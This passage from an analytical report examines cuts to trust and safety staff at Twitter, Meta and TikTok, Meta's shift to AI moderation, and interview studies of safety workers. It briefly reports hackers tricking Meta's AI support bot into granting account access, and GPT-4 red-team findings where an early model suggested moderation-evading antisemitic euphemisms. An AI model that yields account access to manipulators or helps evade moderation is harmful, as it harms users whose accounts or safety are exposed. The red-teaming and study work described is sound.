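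Twitter also took longer to answer users after the cuts. For reports of hateful conduct, the median response time rose from 10 hours to 12 for public posts, and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. (The regulator's press release speaks of waits of "up to 28 hours", but a median of 28 means that half of the users waited longer.)

The staff cuts may not explain all of this delay. X Corp. told the regulator that Twitter received about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in Australia in the nine months before the purchase and about 830,000 in the seven months after it. Reports per day rose by about 23 per cent. The share that Twitter judged to break its rules fell slightly, from 0.86 to 0.75 per cent. Twitter had fewer people to handle more reports, and the figures don't show how much each change contributed to the delay. Handling user reports on a social network is also different work from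 reviewing an AI product.

### Company-wide layoffs and cuts to safety work

No other large company has had to publish a breakdown like Twitter's, so accounts of cuts elsewhere often rely on company-wide layoff totals. Google announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, and Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming service, announced just over 400 two months later. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, laid off about 25 per cent of its staff across 2022 and 2023, according to Klaric (2026) in *The Pulse*. All of these totals include recruiters, salespeople and engineers who did not work on safety.

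The company-wide percentage is a poor estimate of the cuts to safety teams, as Twitter's figures show. Wagner reported that by January 2023 about 5,000 of Twitter's 7,500 employees, or two-thirds, had left or lost their jobs. The trust and safety workforce, which included many contractors, shrank by 30 per cent, while the number of safety engineers fell by 80 per cent. At Meta, the cut to safety work could likewise have been much smaller or larger than 25 per cent.

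Former employees of Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online harassment and disinformation, said that it lost much of its staff in early 2023. They would know which colleagues left with them, but they may not know who joined later or whether another team took over the work. The cuts at Jigsaw also don't show what happened to the staff who enforced the rules on YouTube or in Google Ads. Microsoft's cut to its ethics and society team, often listed alongside these cuts, affected a responsible AI team.

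When asked about its cuts, Meta said that more than 40,000 people worked on safety and security. That total covers a wide range of jobs. "Security" may include people who protect accounts and systems from hackers, and "people" may include contractors, as the 40,000-strong team in Deloitte's study did. A company could dissolve a team of 50 specialists in child exploitation and still report a total above 40,000. To judge a cut, an outsider would need the same count at two dates, split by function and employer, which is roughly what eSafety obtained from X Corp.

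The DSA requires very large platforms to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language. In May 2024 the European Commission questioned X after X's latest report showed almost 20 per cent fewer moderators than its October 2023 report, and coverage of 7 EU languages instead of 11. X therefore kept cutting moderators after the period covered by the Australian figures. The DSA reports may count a moderator who reads both German and Dutch under both languages, and they leave out people who never moderate posts, such as engineers who build detection tools or policy managers who review new features.

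### TikTok's cuts in 2025 and 2026

TikTok cut its trust and safety staff in February 2025 and again in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). At least a dozen people in Singapore lost their jobs in the first round. In the second, TikTok cut about 300 jobs in Dublin, a figure the newspaper took from Bloomberg, and staff in Malaysia said they had been dismissed too. TikTok would not say how many people it had dismissed in Singapore.

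News reports at the time also mentioned more than 450 layoffs in Indonesia, but those were in the technology unit of the shopping business that TikTok runs with Tokopedia. Adding them to the Dublin figure would more than double the apparent cut to safety staff, and some of the Dublin jobs may not have been in trust and safety either.

TikTok described the second round as a reorganisation to concentrate its trust and safety staff in fewer places. It mentioned using new technology to improve safety but did not give AI as the reason for the layoffs. If TikTok moves a job from Dublin to a cheaper office, total headcount may not fall, but the company loses whatever the departing employee knew about abuse in their region.

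### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta has gone furthest in arguing that software can do the work better. In March 2026 it announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors. Those vendors include the consulting firm Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

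The company had some good reasons. Reviewing graphic images all day harms reviewers, and software can read many more posts than they can. Meta says the new systems cover languages that 98 per cent of people online speak, compared with about 80 languages before. In early tests, one system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick users out of their login details, all of which review teams had missed. Another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the reviewers did and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes.

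According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares an AI system's judgements with those of its most experienced reviewers before letting it make real decisions, and uses the system only if it consistently does better than the existing method. Meta says people still write the policies, train and check the systems, rule on appeals over disabled accounts, and contact the police.

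By June 2026, AI was handling about half of the review requests that had once gone to people at Meta, and the company planned to raise the share to 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of the year, according to Financial Times figures cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) refers to staff, but the article describes 90 per cent of review tasks. A company that automates 90 per cent of its review tasks may still need far more than 10 per cent of its reviewers if the software takes the quick, repetitive cases and leaves the difficult ones to people.

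The contractors lost work first, when Meta did not renew some of the vendors' contracts. Meta's layoff figures may not include these outside reviewers. The company also cut about 8,000 jobs across all departments in the spring of 2026, 10 per cent of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people to other work, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026).

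AI may not be the real reason for all of these cuts. Umar Ruhi, a professor at the University of Ottawa, sees a mix of real automation and "AI-washing", in which companies credit AI with job cuts they are making for other reasons. Ruhi lists content operations among the roles Meta cut. The Financial Times' sources said Meta was automating moderation mainly to help pay for its AI investments, which Meta denies. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that Meta also gave up the most aggressive part of a plan to shrink many teams by as much as 60 per cent, because the AI agents that were supposed to take over the work fell short. That plan covered office work across the company, so the agents' shortcomings there are weak evidence about moderation, where AI has had years of use and millions of past decisions to learn from.

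Meta's main evidence for the quality of its AI moderation is a set of tests in which the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 per cent more violations. That is a real improvement if it holds up in daily use, but Meta has not said how often the human reviewers were wrong, so the number of remaining mistakes could be small or large. The total could also rise if the AI makes more decisions than people did. With twice as many decisions, a system that makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes per decision will make 74 per cent more mistakes overall.

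Employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that some moderation groups had become "skeleton teams" and that automated systems removed legitimate posts because they missed nuance, especially in languages other than English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that one employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

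Second-hand reports disagree about the size of these cuts. Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that they shrank by half or two-thirds, which would leave the worst affected with a third. In both reports some teams lost half their staff, and neither gives the number of teams.

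The employees' accounts and Meta's test results could both be right. An average across all languages and types of content can improve while the results for satire in Turkish or political slang in Portuguese get worse. Staff are also more likely to hear about failures, since people rarely complain about correct decisions. Repro Uncensored, an outside group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, which is consistent with the employees' accounts. But the group can count only the cases it learns about, and it may have learned about more as the issue drew attention. Employees had also told the Financial Times that Meta was moving too fast and lacked adequate performance measures. Meta rejected those claims.

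Even if Meta's figures are accurate, they measure only how well its systems enforce existing rules on posts. Better filters do nothing about abuse that the policy leaves out, as in the invented image-editing example. Meta's models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. When a new kind of abuse appears, someone still has to recognise it and make the first decisions. Meta says it will keep experts for this and strengthen its specialist team. Automation is therefore a good replacement for people who applied settled rules thousands of times a day, but a weaker one for those who noticed what the rules had missed.

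An average test score also does not measure how attackers adapt. Hutchinson reports that in 2026 hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. The bot may well have answered most ordinary requests correctly, but the hackers needed only one kind of request that it handled badly, and they could repeat it.

### Tools, knowledge and authority

A head count does not measure a team's tools, knowledge or authority, but the regulator asked X Corp. about its tools. As of May 2023, Twitter had no automated tool for finding hateful conduct in direct messages and relied entirely on user reports. It identified 18 such messages in 16 months. It also had no tool to detect a "pile-on", in which many accounts attack one person at once. More reviewers would not have found messages that nobody reported. Engineers could have built a tool to find them, but Twitter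 had lost four-fifths of its safety engineers.

When a company cuts engineers, it may see no difference for a few months because the classifiers they built keep running. Then abusers change their wording, or the company adds a product that generates images instead of text, and nobody is left who knows how to retrain the classifiers. A headcount on the day of the layoffs would show the savings but not the later decline in detection.

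Lost expertise is even harder to measure from staffing figures. X Corp. reported that no staff worked solely on hateful conduct before or after the purchase, and that a broader team covered it along with other subjects. The reported change was therefore zero, but that team may have kept its experts or lost all of them. Twitter also disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers, in December 2022 and did not replace it. The advisers were not staff, so losing them did not affect the head count, but Twitter lost a regular source of warnings from people who work with victims of abuse.

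A fully staffed trust and safety team may still lack authority. Roth wanted Twitter to ban Donald Trump's account on 6 January 2021, the day of the attack on the US Capitol, but senior colleagues overruled him. Twitter banned the account two days later. Roth's team was roughly at full strength at the time, and he says it had a written process for such decisions.

A change at Meta in 2025 affected authority over new products more directly than any of its moderation cuts. The company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its reviews of new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. These reviews check before release whether a feature might invade users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. For years, almost all of the reviewers had been people, as WYSU's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reports. Under the new system, the product team fills in a questionnaire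 and an AI system assesses the risks from the answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*.

Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep a separate process for products in the EU. It told Burleigh (2025, *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*) that people would still handle new or complex issues. That October, Meta told staff in its risk division that it would eliminate some of their positions, according to Fox Business' *Meta cuts 600 jobs amid AI expansion push*.

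Many product changes are minor, and a reviewer who no longer has to read about a new button colour has more time for an image generator. But it is hard to decide which changes are minor. The safety staff at SnickSnack, the textbook's invented company, spotted the danger in its new videos because they remembered an earlier case. A product manager filling in a form might not have thought of it, and an automated review based on that form could then have classed the videos as low risk without anyone consulting the safety staff, even though the company still employed them.

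## Interviews with trust and safety workers about the cuts

Interviews with trust and safety workers give some idea of the knowledge and influence that staffing figures leave out. Three studies give the fullest accounts, though one relies on evidence from before the cuts began.

### Three studies

*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) draws on six online workshops held in June and July 2022, a few months before Elon Musk bought Twitter. The 33 participants had 230 years of moderation experience between them. They included current and former staff of Meta, Twitter, Google and Discord, as well as academics, people from nonprofits and a journalist. In groups of four to seven, they listed the obstacles to moderating well and picked the most important. Then, in pairs, they mapped how moderation works and redrew the map as if money and technology were no obstacle.

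Participants said company leaders were reluctant to pay for safety and often preferred building new products to reducing the risks of existing ones. They described chronic burnout, frequent turnover, and isolation from the colleagues closest to their work. Although the study came out in September 2025, after three years of layoffs, these complaints are better evidence of the profession's poor health before the cuts than of the cuts' effects.

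For *The End of Trust and Safety?*, Moran and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 trust and safety professionals in the context of the 2022–23 layoffs. The participants came from gaming companies, online marketplaces and AI platforms. Layoffs, reorganisations and narrower duties had unsettled their work, and the researchers treat this as a possible threat to the profession's existence. According to a summary by Shulruff and Menking, the combination of extreme content, insecure jobs and public misunderstanding harmed participants' well-being. Participants also struggled with cases that didn't fit a policy's wording and with their dependence on other teams.

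Some workers suspected that companies were cutting back as an experiment. In *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, Dean Jackson (2025), a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, quotes a participant who thought companies were trying to find out "how little moderation they can do" around elections. Others still thought that safety paid for itself, because Coca-Cola would not advertise next to a white supremacist post. Jackson doubts that advertisers' concerns give safety staff much protection. Advertisers left X after Musk's cuts, but some later returned, and Meta's share price reached a record after the company loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025. Share prices move for many reasons, including enthusiasm about AI, so the record shows only that the rule changes did not deter investors much.

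Shulruff and Menking conducted the largest of the three studies, interviewing 47 current or former trust and safety professionals between June 2023 and July 2024. Most were or had been managers or directors, and nearly three-quarters had worked in the field for at least ten years. All but two still worked in the technology industry, in or close to trust and safety. The study therefore mostly covers people who kept their jobs through the layoffs or found new ones.

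### Knowledge that leaves with people

Shulruff and Menking argue that trust and safety professionals' expertise rests on judgement, curiosity and collaboration, and involves emotion. An investigator or policy writer needs enough empathy to understand what a user is going through and enough scepticism not to believe everything the user says. Interviewees talked about looking for more context, checking their own biases and listening to people they strongly disagreed with.

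An interviewee the study calls Chloe gave the example of a woman in Saudi Arabia who asks a company to take down material about women driving. Chloe said keeping it up would not win women the right to drive but might get that woman killed, so staff have to find a way to protect her. A written rule on political speech could easily lead them to keep the material up. Another interviewee, Sam, said the rules are never finished because the world, the company, the technology and the ways people misuse it all keep changing.

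Shulruff and Menking found that staff used the same skills to test new products for flaws and to explain risks to engineers, lawyers and salespeople. Much of this work depends on knowing whom to ask and being someone they will listen to. A company can lose this knowledge in a layoff even if it keeps its policy documents. A new employee can read a rule but may not know which case led to it or which engineer can fix a problem quickly.

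None of the three studies compared the same team before and after a layoff. Their support for the idea that companies lost institutional memory comes mainly from showing what kind of knowledge the staff had.

Jackson (2025), in *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*, interviewed Jeff Allen for a podcast with two law professors. Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, is now chief research officer of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit whose members work in trust and safety. He said he had little data, but as far as he could tell, companies had mostly spread the layoffs evenly and had not singled out trust and safety. The exceptions he knew of were at Meta, where an unusually large share of user researchers and partnership managers lost their jobs.

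User researchers ran surveys and focus groups in which people described their bad experiences with a product. They are among the most likely to hear about abuse that existing policies don't cover, because they ask open questions instead of counting rule violations. A company may not classify them as trust and safety staff, so a count of safety jobs could miss the loss of these researchers.

Allen also mentioned Turkey, where President Erdoğan threatened to shut off platforms that did not remove his political opponents. Twitter complied soon after laying off the employees who, in Allen's view, might have negotiated a better outcome. Allen did not claim to have worked at Twitter, and nobody can know what those employees would have achieved, but they would have known that a company does not always have to give in to such a threat.

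### Burnout and careers

Burnout means emotional exhaustion, detachment from other people, and a feeling of achieving little. Some of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees described impatience, despair, isolation and constant alertness to danger after repeated exposure to abuse. Others coped better. One said that child sexual abuse material did not affect her as deeply as it affected many colleagues. Another said that her own past experiences helped her do the work, although managers had worried that the material would be too distressing for people with similar experiences. Interviewees also found the problems interesting, admired their colleagues and wanted to protect people, which helps explain why many stayed so long.

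Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026), in *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession*, think that exhaustion is often a symptom of "moral injury", a term they borrow from research on military veterans. It refers to the harm people suffer when they do, witness or fail to prevent something they believe is deeply wrong. A safety employee may suffer it after a company ignores a danger it could have reduced. Someone who has been laid off may suffer it from knowing that the work will now weaken or stop. The essay calls for research and has no figures on how common moral injury is in the field, but it offers a plausible reason why therapy and wellness sessions might not help much if the company keeps making the same decisions.

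Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, spoke to workers in July 2025 at TrustCon, TSPA's annual conference. They said colleagues were coping by resigning, taking medical leave for burnout, or "quiet quitting", which means staying in a job but doing only the minimum (*Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?*, Platformer, 2025). Someone who has quietly quit still counts in a company's staff total, but in a launch review might answer the questions on the form without looking for abuses it does not mention.

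Blackwell's workshops show that burnout existed before the cuts, so the layoffs cannot have caused all of it. They may have made it worse by leaving fewer people with more work and making the remaining jobs less secure. The interviews make this likely, but they can't show how much of today's burnout comes from the cuts.

The layoffs also left safety workers with fewer places to work. Before them, a specialist who disliked one company's decisions could often move to a competitor. In Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025), readers described a shrinking industry in which workers who publicly criticised an employer might not find another job. TSPA's *Navigating the Headwinds* describes layoffs breaking up teams during 2025. Allen was more hopeful, saying that many who had lost jobs now worked for regulators and civil society groups, where their knowledge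 could still influence companies.

The next generation of trust and safety workers may find it harder to learn the job. More than a third of Shulruff and Menking's 47 interviewees had once worked in content moderation or customer service. Only three had less than six years' experience, though that may reflect how the researchers recruited them. If companies hand most front-line reviewing to AI, as Meta is doing, fewer people will see thousands of ordinary cases before they have to decide an unusual one. The effect on launch reviews could take years to appear, because today's senior staff already have this experience.

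### Responsibility without much authority

Shulruff and Menking's interviewees felt responsible for protecting users but often lacked the power to act on what they knew. For *Trust and Safety: What's in a Name?* (2025), Weigl and Bodó interviewed 19 people in the field, from moderators to executives. They similarly found that trust and safety staff lacked the visibility, resources and authority to do their jobs properly, and that many companies were giving the work lower priority.

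This weakness also predates the layoffs. Allen recalled that after the Russian interference scandal, Facebook asked every product team to set up its own group to look for harmful uses, and that the company took this seriously. Then, in early 2021, it reorganised its civic integrity team, which dealt with harms to elections and public life. About half of the team's members learned that there were no more integrity jobs for them and that they would have to find other work at the company.

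In Allen's experience, companies often act on a risk only after it has become public. A few employees notice a problem and warn about it, sometimes for a year, without getting much attention. Then a newspaper reports it, and the employees use the bad publicity to get the fix they had already proposed. To outsiders, the company seems to have missed a problem that some of its staff had foreseen.

Danielle Citron, one of the law professors on the podcast, has advised technology companies on online abuse since about 2009. She recalled that after people broadcast rapes on Facebook Live, Mark Zuckerberg hired 3,000 more moderators instead of slowing down the product. These moderators handled abuse after a launch that safety staff had been unable to delay. A small team that can postpone a release may be more useful for launch reviews than 3,000 people who see the results afterwards.

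Layoffs may nevertheless have reduced the influence safety staff had. Jackson recounts that in 2020, Zuckerberg told President Trump "I have a staff problem" while discussing one of Trump's posts, because Facebook employees were pressing the company to act on it. Employees could press hard while technology companies were competing to hire them, but Facebook laid many of them off two years later. If workers everywhere became more afraid of losing their jobs, the cuts at Twitter and Meta could have reduced safety staff's influence even at companies that laid nobody off.

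Newton took the absence of public protest at TrustCon as a sign of surrender, and many readers objected. Some feared the kind of threats and harassment that Yoel Roth suffered after leaving Twitter. Chris Roberts, a trust and safety leader, replied that the work can succeed only behind the scenes, through internal arguments and detailed guidance. Public silence is therefore weak evidence that nobody objects inside a company, and outsiders rarely hear about the objections that succeed. Workers at the conference told Newton that their daily jobs had mostly stayed the same.

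### Decline, compliance or indifference

In March 2023, soon after the first layoffs, the law professor Kate Klonick wrote that a golden age of tech accountability was over, as executives had begun to treat safety teams as a cost. That June, Newton asked whether trust and safety had peaked, and suggested that companies' investment in moderation might have been highest between Trump's election in 2016 and the start of Joe Biden's presidency.

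By July 2025, Newton thought the answer was obvious. Companies had kept laying people off and had also withdrawn rules they once enforced. X had stopped using an outside supplier's tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, and NBC then found hundreds of posts an hour advertising such material for sale. X said it would use its own technology. X appears to have lost a tool as well as people, though the timing alone does not prove that dropping the tool caused the posts.

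Citron and Waldman (2026), in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, argue that the field is turning into legal compliance, though it appears to be collapsing. They say paperwork has replaced the collaboration through which people inside and outside companies once pushed for safer products. Citron draws on her years of advising companies, and Waldman on field research into how technology firms put laws into practice.

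They rely on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's idea of legal endogeneity, which holds that the companies that have to obey a law also shape what it means in practice. Waldman explained on the podcast that lawyers turn the law into memos and policies, product managers turn those into plans, and engineers turn the plans into code. Each group interprets what it receives according to its own training and idea of its job. For example, a duty to reduce the risk of sexual images might begin as a question about protecting women and end as a requirement that some filter exist.

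Waldman thinks cost-cutting is only part of the explanation. He said that replacing broad cooperation across a company with a single compliance department would have caused problems even without the firings. If he is right, a company could rehire everyone it dismissed and still review its products badly.

Jackson replied in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* (2025) that compliance is the wrong explanation for recent harms. He pointed to Meta's weaker hate speech rules, Grok's praise of Hitler, and teenagers' harmful conversations with AI chatbots. He attributed the spread of AI spam, non-consensual nudity and violent hate speech to "an apparent lack of concern for potential consequences". He also thought Citron and Waldman had paid too little attention to politics, arguing that public pressure and the threat of regulation had brought about many of the field's achievements.

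A trust and safety worker at a large platform, whom Platformer did not name, defended regulation more directly. The worker said the DSA raises the minimum companies must do and leaves them free to do more if customers and politicians start to demand it again. The worker thought the earlier idealism had not worked. Matheus Bevilacqua, who had worked on safety at Uber and Zoom, saw the opposite effect in companies that once asked how to prevent harm and now asked how little they could do without being fined.

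Workers generally seem to favour regulation. Allen reported that 84 per cent of the Integrity Institute's members who answered a survey around mid-2024 wanted more regulation of social media. These members know the industry well, but because their group was founded partly to influence companies from outside, they may favour regulation more than their colleagues do. Allen added that much depends on the type of rule.

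Compliance with the DSA cannot explain the first cuts, because Twitter's mass layoffs began before the DSA imposed any duties on the company. Much of the later retreat took place in the United States, where the DSA does not apply. Jackson's explanation fits those events better. Citron and Waldman's argument is more useful for understanding what companies did with the staff they kept, especially in Europe. A company could easily relax its rules in one country while producing careful reports in another.

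Jackson asked Waldman why companies would do only what the law requires. Waldman answered that they can do more if they have enough people who see themselves as guardians of users and who have allies in other departments. Layoffs therefore matter more to Citron and Waldman's theory than Waldman suggested, because a company that dismisses those people is more likely to end up with only paperwork.

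### Consequences for AI launches

These writers disagree mainly about social media, but their explanations also suggest different ways a harmful AI product could get released. For example, a company might launch an image-editing tool that users immediately use to make fake nude images of their classmates.

If Klonick and Newton are right about a general decline, the company most likely carried out fewer reviews, or its reviewers didn't know about this kind of abuse. An investigator would expect to find no safety assessment, or one that didn't mention sexual images. In that case, hiring experienced staff and giving them time should help.

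Citron and Waldman's account suggests that the company would complete an assessment on time and the right department would approve it. The assessment might even list sexual images as a serious risk. But the tests would be easy to pass, or nobody would check that a promised safeguard worked. More staff would not help much if their main task were to complete the assessment. They would need a say in the product's design and the power to delay the product.

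According to Jackson, even if the review had been excellent, an executive would have released the tool despite the review's warnings. The threat of a heavy fine or a public scandal might have changed that decision.

The worker quoted by Platformer would expect the DSA to make some difference. A service it covers should at least have considered the danger, and might have stronger safeguards in Europe than in the United States. Meta's decision to keep a separate review process for products in the EU, while automating most reviews elsewhere, is consistent with this but is little evidence of how good the EU reviews are.

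These situations can look almost the same from outside. Internal documents would help tell them apart, particularly if they recorded what the reviewers asked for and whether they got it.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

Blackwell, who has worked at Facebook and Twitter, first approached people she already knew, partly to protect participants who might get into trouble for talking. Shulruff and Menking recruited people at professional events and then through other participants. The samples were therefore not random. Both methods make it easier to find people with a strong attachment to the field and can bring in friends who share the same opinions.

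Six Black Americans described their work in trust and safety for Columbia Journalism Review's *Black in Moderation*. Others gave interviews but withdrew, probably out of fear, after layoffs spread and safety workers received death threats. The people who felt most exposed are therefore likely to be missing, and some of them may have had the most serious things to report.

Former employees can speak more freely, but they may also want to show that the company was wrong to let them go. Current employees could lose their jobs for criticizing the company. This affects who speaks on the record. In Blackwell's sample, only one of the 16 participants who agreed to be named worked for a major technology company at the time, compared with 11 of the 17 who stayed anonymous.

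People also tend to describe their own motives favourably. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said they mainly wanted to protect users. But Shulruff and Menking also discuss a 2023 study by Denyer Willis, who interviewed 64 people and observed a group of staff from several companies. Denyer Willis concluded that trust and safety professionals mainly protect their employers. Both could be true of the same person, because removing a fraudster helps the user and the company. The two aims are most likely to conflict in a launch review, and what people say in an interview may not reliably predict what they would do there.

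Participants' confidentiality agreements kept much of the most useful detail out of the interviews. Shulruff and Menking did not ask anyone to break one, and they let participants see the transcripts and a draft of the paper. These were sensible protections for people who had taken a risk, but they mean readers are unlikely to learn from the study why a company released a particular product when it did.

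The samples also miss some of the workers the cuts affected most. Twitter lost a larger share of its safety engineers than of its other safety staff, yet only one of Shulruff and Menking's 47 interviewees reported having been an engineer. Blackwell acknowledges that her workshops included few low-paid contract moderators, and that most participants were white, highly educated and from Western countries.

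Direct evidence about AI launches is even scarcer. Blackwell's workshops took place before ChatGPT existed. Shulruff and Menking interviewed people during the first wave of generative AI products, but for a history of the whole field. Moran and colleagues included people from AI platforms, though their main findings concern the profession and its members' well-being. The AI sessions at TrustCon in 2025 mostly treated nudification apps and generated content as new kinds of abuse for platforms to handle. In her opening speech there, Charlotte Willner, who runs TSPA, cited a version of Grok for children as an example of a questionable business decision, but she was speaking as a critic, not as someone who had reviewed it. People who left Twitter in November 2022 can describe how the company used to check new features, but not how xAI checked Grok.

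## Hiring and budgets: whether trust and safety staff moved into AI companies

When an investigator leaves Twitter for an AI company, Twitter loses years of knowledge about abuse, but the AI company gains it and may launch safer products. If many people made this move, the cuts may have done less damage to AI launches than the staffing figures suggest. No published source appears to measure how many did. The evidence consists of the career histories of a few people, descriptions of outside testers, short company statements and one vendor's anecdotes.

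### Individual careers

Dave Willner's career is the best-documented example. He joined Facebook in 2008 to help users reset their passwords, then became one of its first moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*. He left in 2013 and later built the community policy team at Airbnb, where he worked from 2015 to 2021. He then consulted for OpenAI before becoming its first head of trust and safety. NDTV reports that he started in that role in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out.

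Willner, who ran trust and safety at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT, had long experience dealing with abuse on social media. But the cuts did not lead to his hiring. He had left Facebook nine years before they began, and he took the OpenAI job eight months before Elon Musk bought Twitter.

Willner left OpenAI in July 2023, saying that the growing demands of the job were affecting his family life. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, temporarily took over direct management of the team, and Willner agreed to advise the company until the end of the year (Reuters, *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down*, 2023). His departure after about 17 months leading the team shows that an AI company can lose an expert soon after hiring them, even without layoffs.

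Willner later co-founded Zentropi, which makes a small language model for classifying content, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Dave Willner*. Alice Hunsberger, one of the two executives who wrote about generative AI for INSEAD, also moved to an AI company. According to Tech Policy Press' *Alice Hunsberger*, she headed trust and safety at the dating apps OkCupid and Grindr and at PartnerHero, an outsourcing firm, before taking the same role at Musubi. Musubi sells AI products to trust and safety teams. In All Tech Is Human's *Alice Hunsberger profile interview*, she calls herself a "translator" who brings the needs of those teams and users into the design of the technology.

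A count of trust and safety people who now work in AI would include both of them. But Zentropi and Musubi make software for finding abuse. They may help many platforms moderate better without having any say in when another company releases a chatbot.

Other people did not find a new job. A practitioner in Tech Policy Press' *Through to Thriving* said that many strong professionals were out of work or worried about their careers. In December 2025 the Washington Post quoted Willner in a story about US moves to deny visas to people involved in content moderation. Those moves might make it harder for some people to take jobs in the US, such as an investigator who lost a job in Dublin and wants one in San Francisco.

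### The experts who tested GPT-4

AI companies can also use this expertise without hiring permanent staff. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked more than 50 outside experts to test the model. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes these experts as coming "primarily from Trust and Safety and cybersecurity backgrounds". If so, people with trust and safety experience would have had a large part in one of the most important early launches.

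OpenAI's own account doesn't support this. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists 13 fields: fairness, alignment research (how to make AI systems do what people intend), industry trust and safety, disinformation and misinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. The card applies the word "primarily" to all 13, but Gillespie and colleagues seem to have kept only two of them.

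The card does not break the total down by field. If the 50 people were split evenly, each field would have had about four, so trust and safety and cybersecurity together would have had about eight. Adding the misinformation experts, whose work overlaps with trust and safety, would make about 12. The split may have been uneven, but nothing in the card suggests that these three fields made up most of the group.

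The November 2022 layoffs also came too late to supply the first experts, whom OpenAI began recruiting in August, more than two months before Musk bought Twitter. People who lost their jobs in November could have joined later, but the list of fields doesn't show whether any did.

OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts was biased. It picked people with research or industry experience, most of whom had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and it thought this probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. A contract moderator who had spent years on abuse in Amharic or Tagalog would have been less likely to be invited.

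The experts tested early versions of GPT-4 and later ones with unfinished safeguards, soon enough for OpenAI to use their findings to decide what to fix. One published test asked for an antisemitic statement worded so that Twitter would not remove it, a tactic familiar to moderators. An early version suggested euphemisms. The launch version did not, but it still produced a sentence expressing dislike of people who follow Judaism. OpenAI chose its examples to illustrate particular problems, so they don't show how often such failures occurred.

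For a later model, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists outside red teamers by name. The names alone don't show whether any of them had worked in trust and safety or lost a job there, though a researcher could look up each person's career.

### Extremism specialists

AI companies have turned to outside organisations for help with violent extremism. *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (Kaye, 2026) describes ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired to help users in crisis. When a company's system flags a user as at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, ThroughLine finds a suitable service from a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. ThroughLine's founder, former youth worker Elliot Taylor, would like the startup to cover violent extremism as well.

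ThroughLine was discussing this with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online hate that began after a terrorist murdered 51 Muslim worshippers in New Zealand in 2019. The new tool would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services. It was in testing in April 2026 and had no release date. Reuters first reported that users showing extremist tendencies "will be" directed to such support, then changed this to "could be".

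Kaye does not report that any AI company recruited its own extremism specialists. Under the plan, the Christchurch Call would supply the guidance and ThroughLine would build the tool. The specialists would affect what happens to some users after a chatbot flags them, but would have little influence on what the chatbot says or when a company releases it.

Their knowledge could still help before a launch. Taylor points out that if a chatbot ends the conversation when someone discloses a crisis, nobody else knows what happened and the person may still be without support. A reviewer who has worked with people in crisis could ask for a test of what the chatbot does after it refuses.

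OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Christchurch Call in November 2023 (Axios, *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content*, 2023), so they have had contact with experts in this field for some time. But some testing still happens outside the companies. A Christchurch Call Foundation adviser describes testing 11 chatbots for the risk that they could radicalise users (Jankowicz, *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, 2026). Publishing poor results may embarrass a developer into fixing its product, but the foundation cannot delay its release.

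AI companies have also recruited staff from intelligence agencies, but for a different purpose. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic want protection from foreign spies. This work is information security, as the Stanford textbook uses the term. A former CIA officer might also know how to recognise a foreign propaganda campaign, but someone hired to stop the theft of a company's models may never see a user's abuse report.

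### Teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI has described the people who review dangerous conversations only in general terms. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* quotes a company statement that its systems send the conversations of users who appear to be planning to harm others to "a small team trained on our usage policies". The team can ban accounts. In a later statement about a dispute with the New York Times over users' data, OpenAI said it would build fully automated detection and pass only serious misuse and critical risks to "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers".

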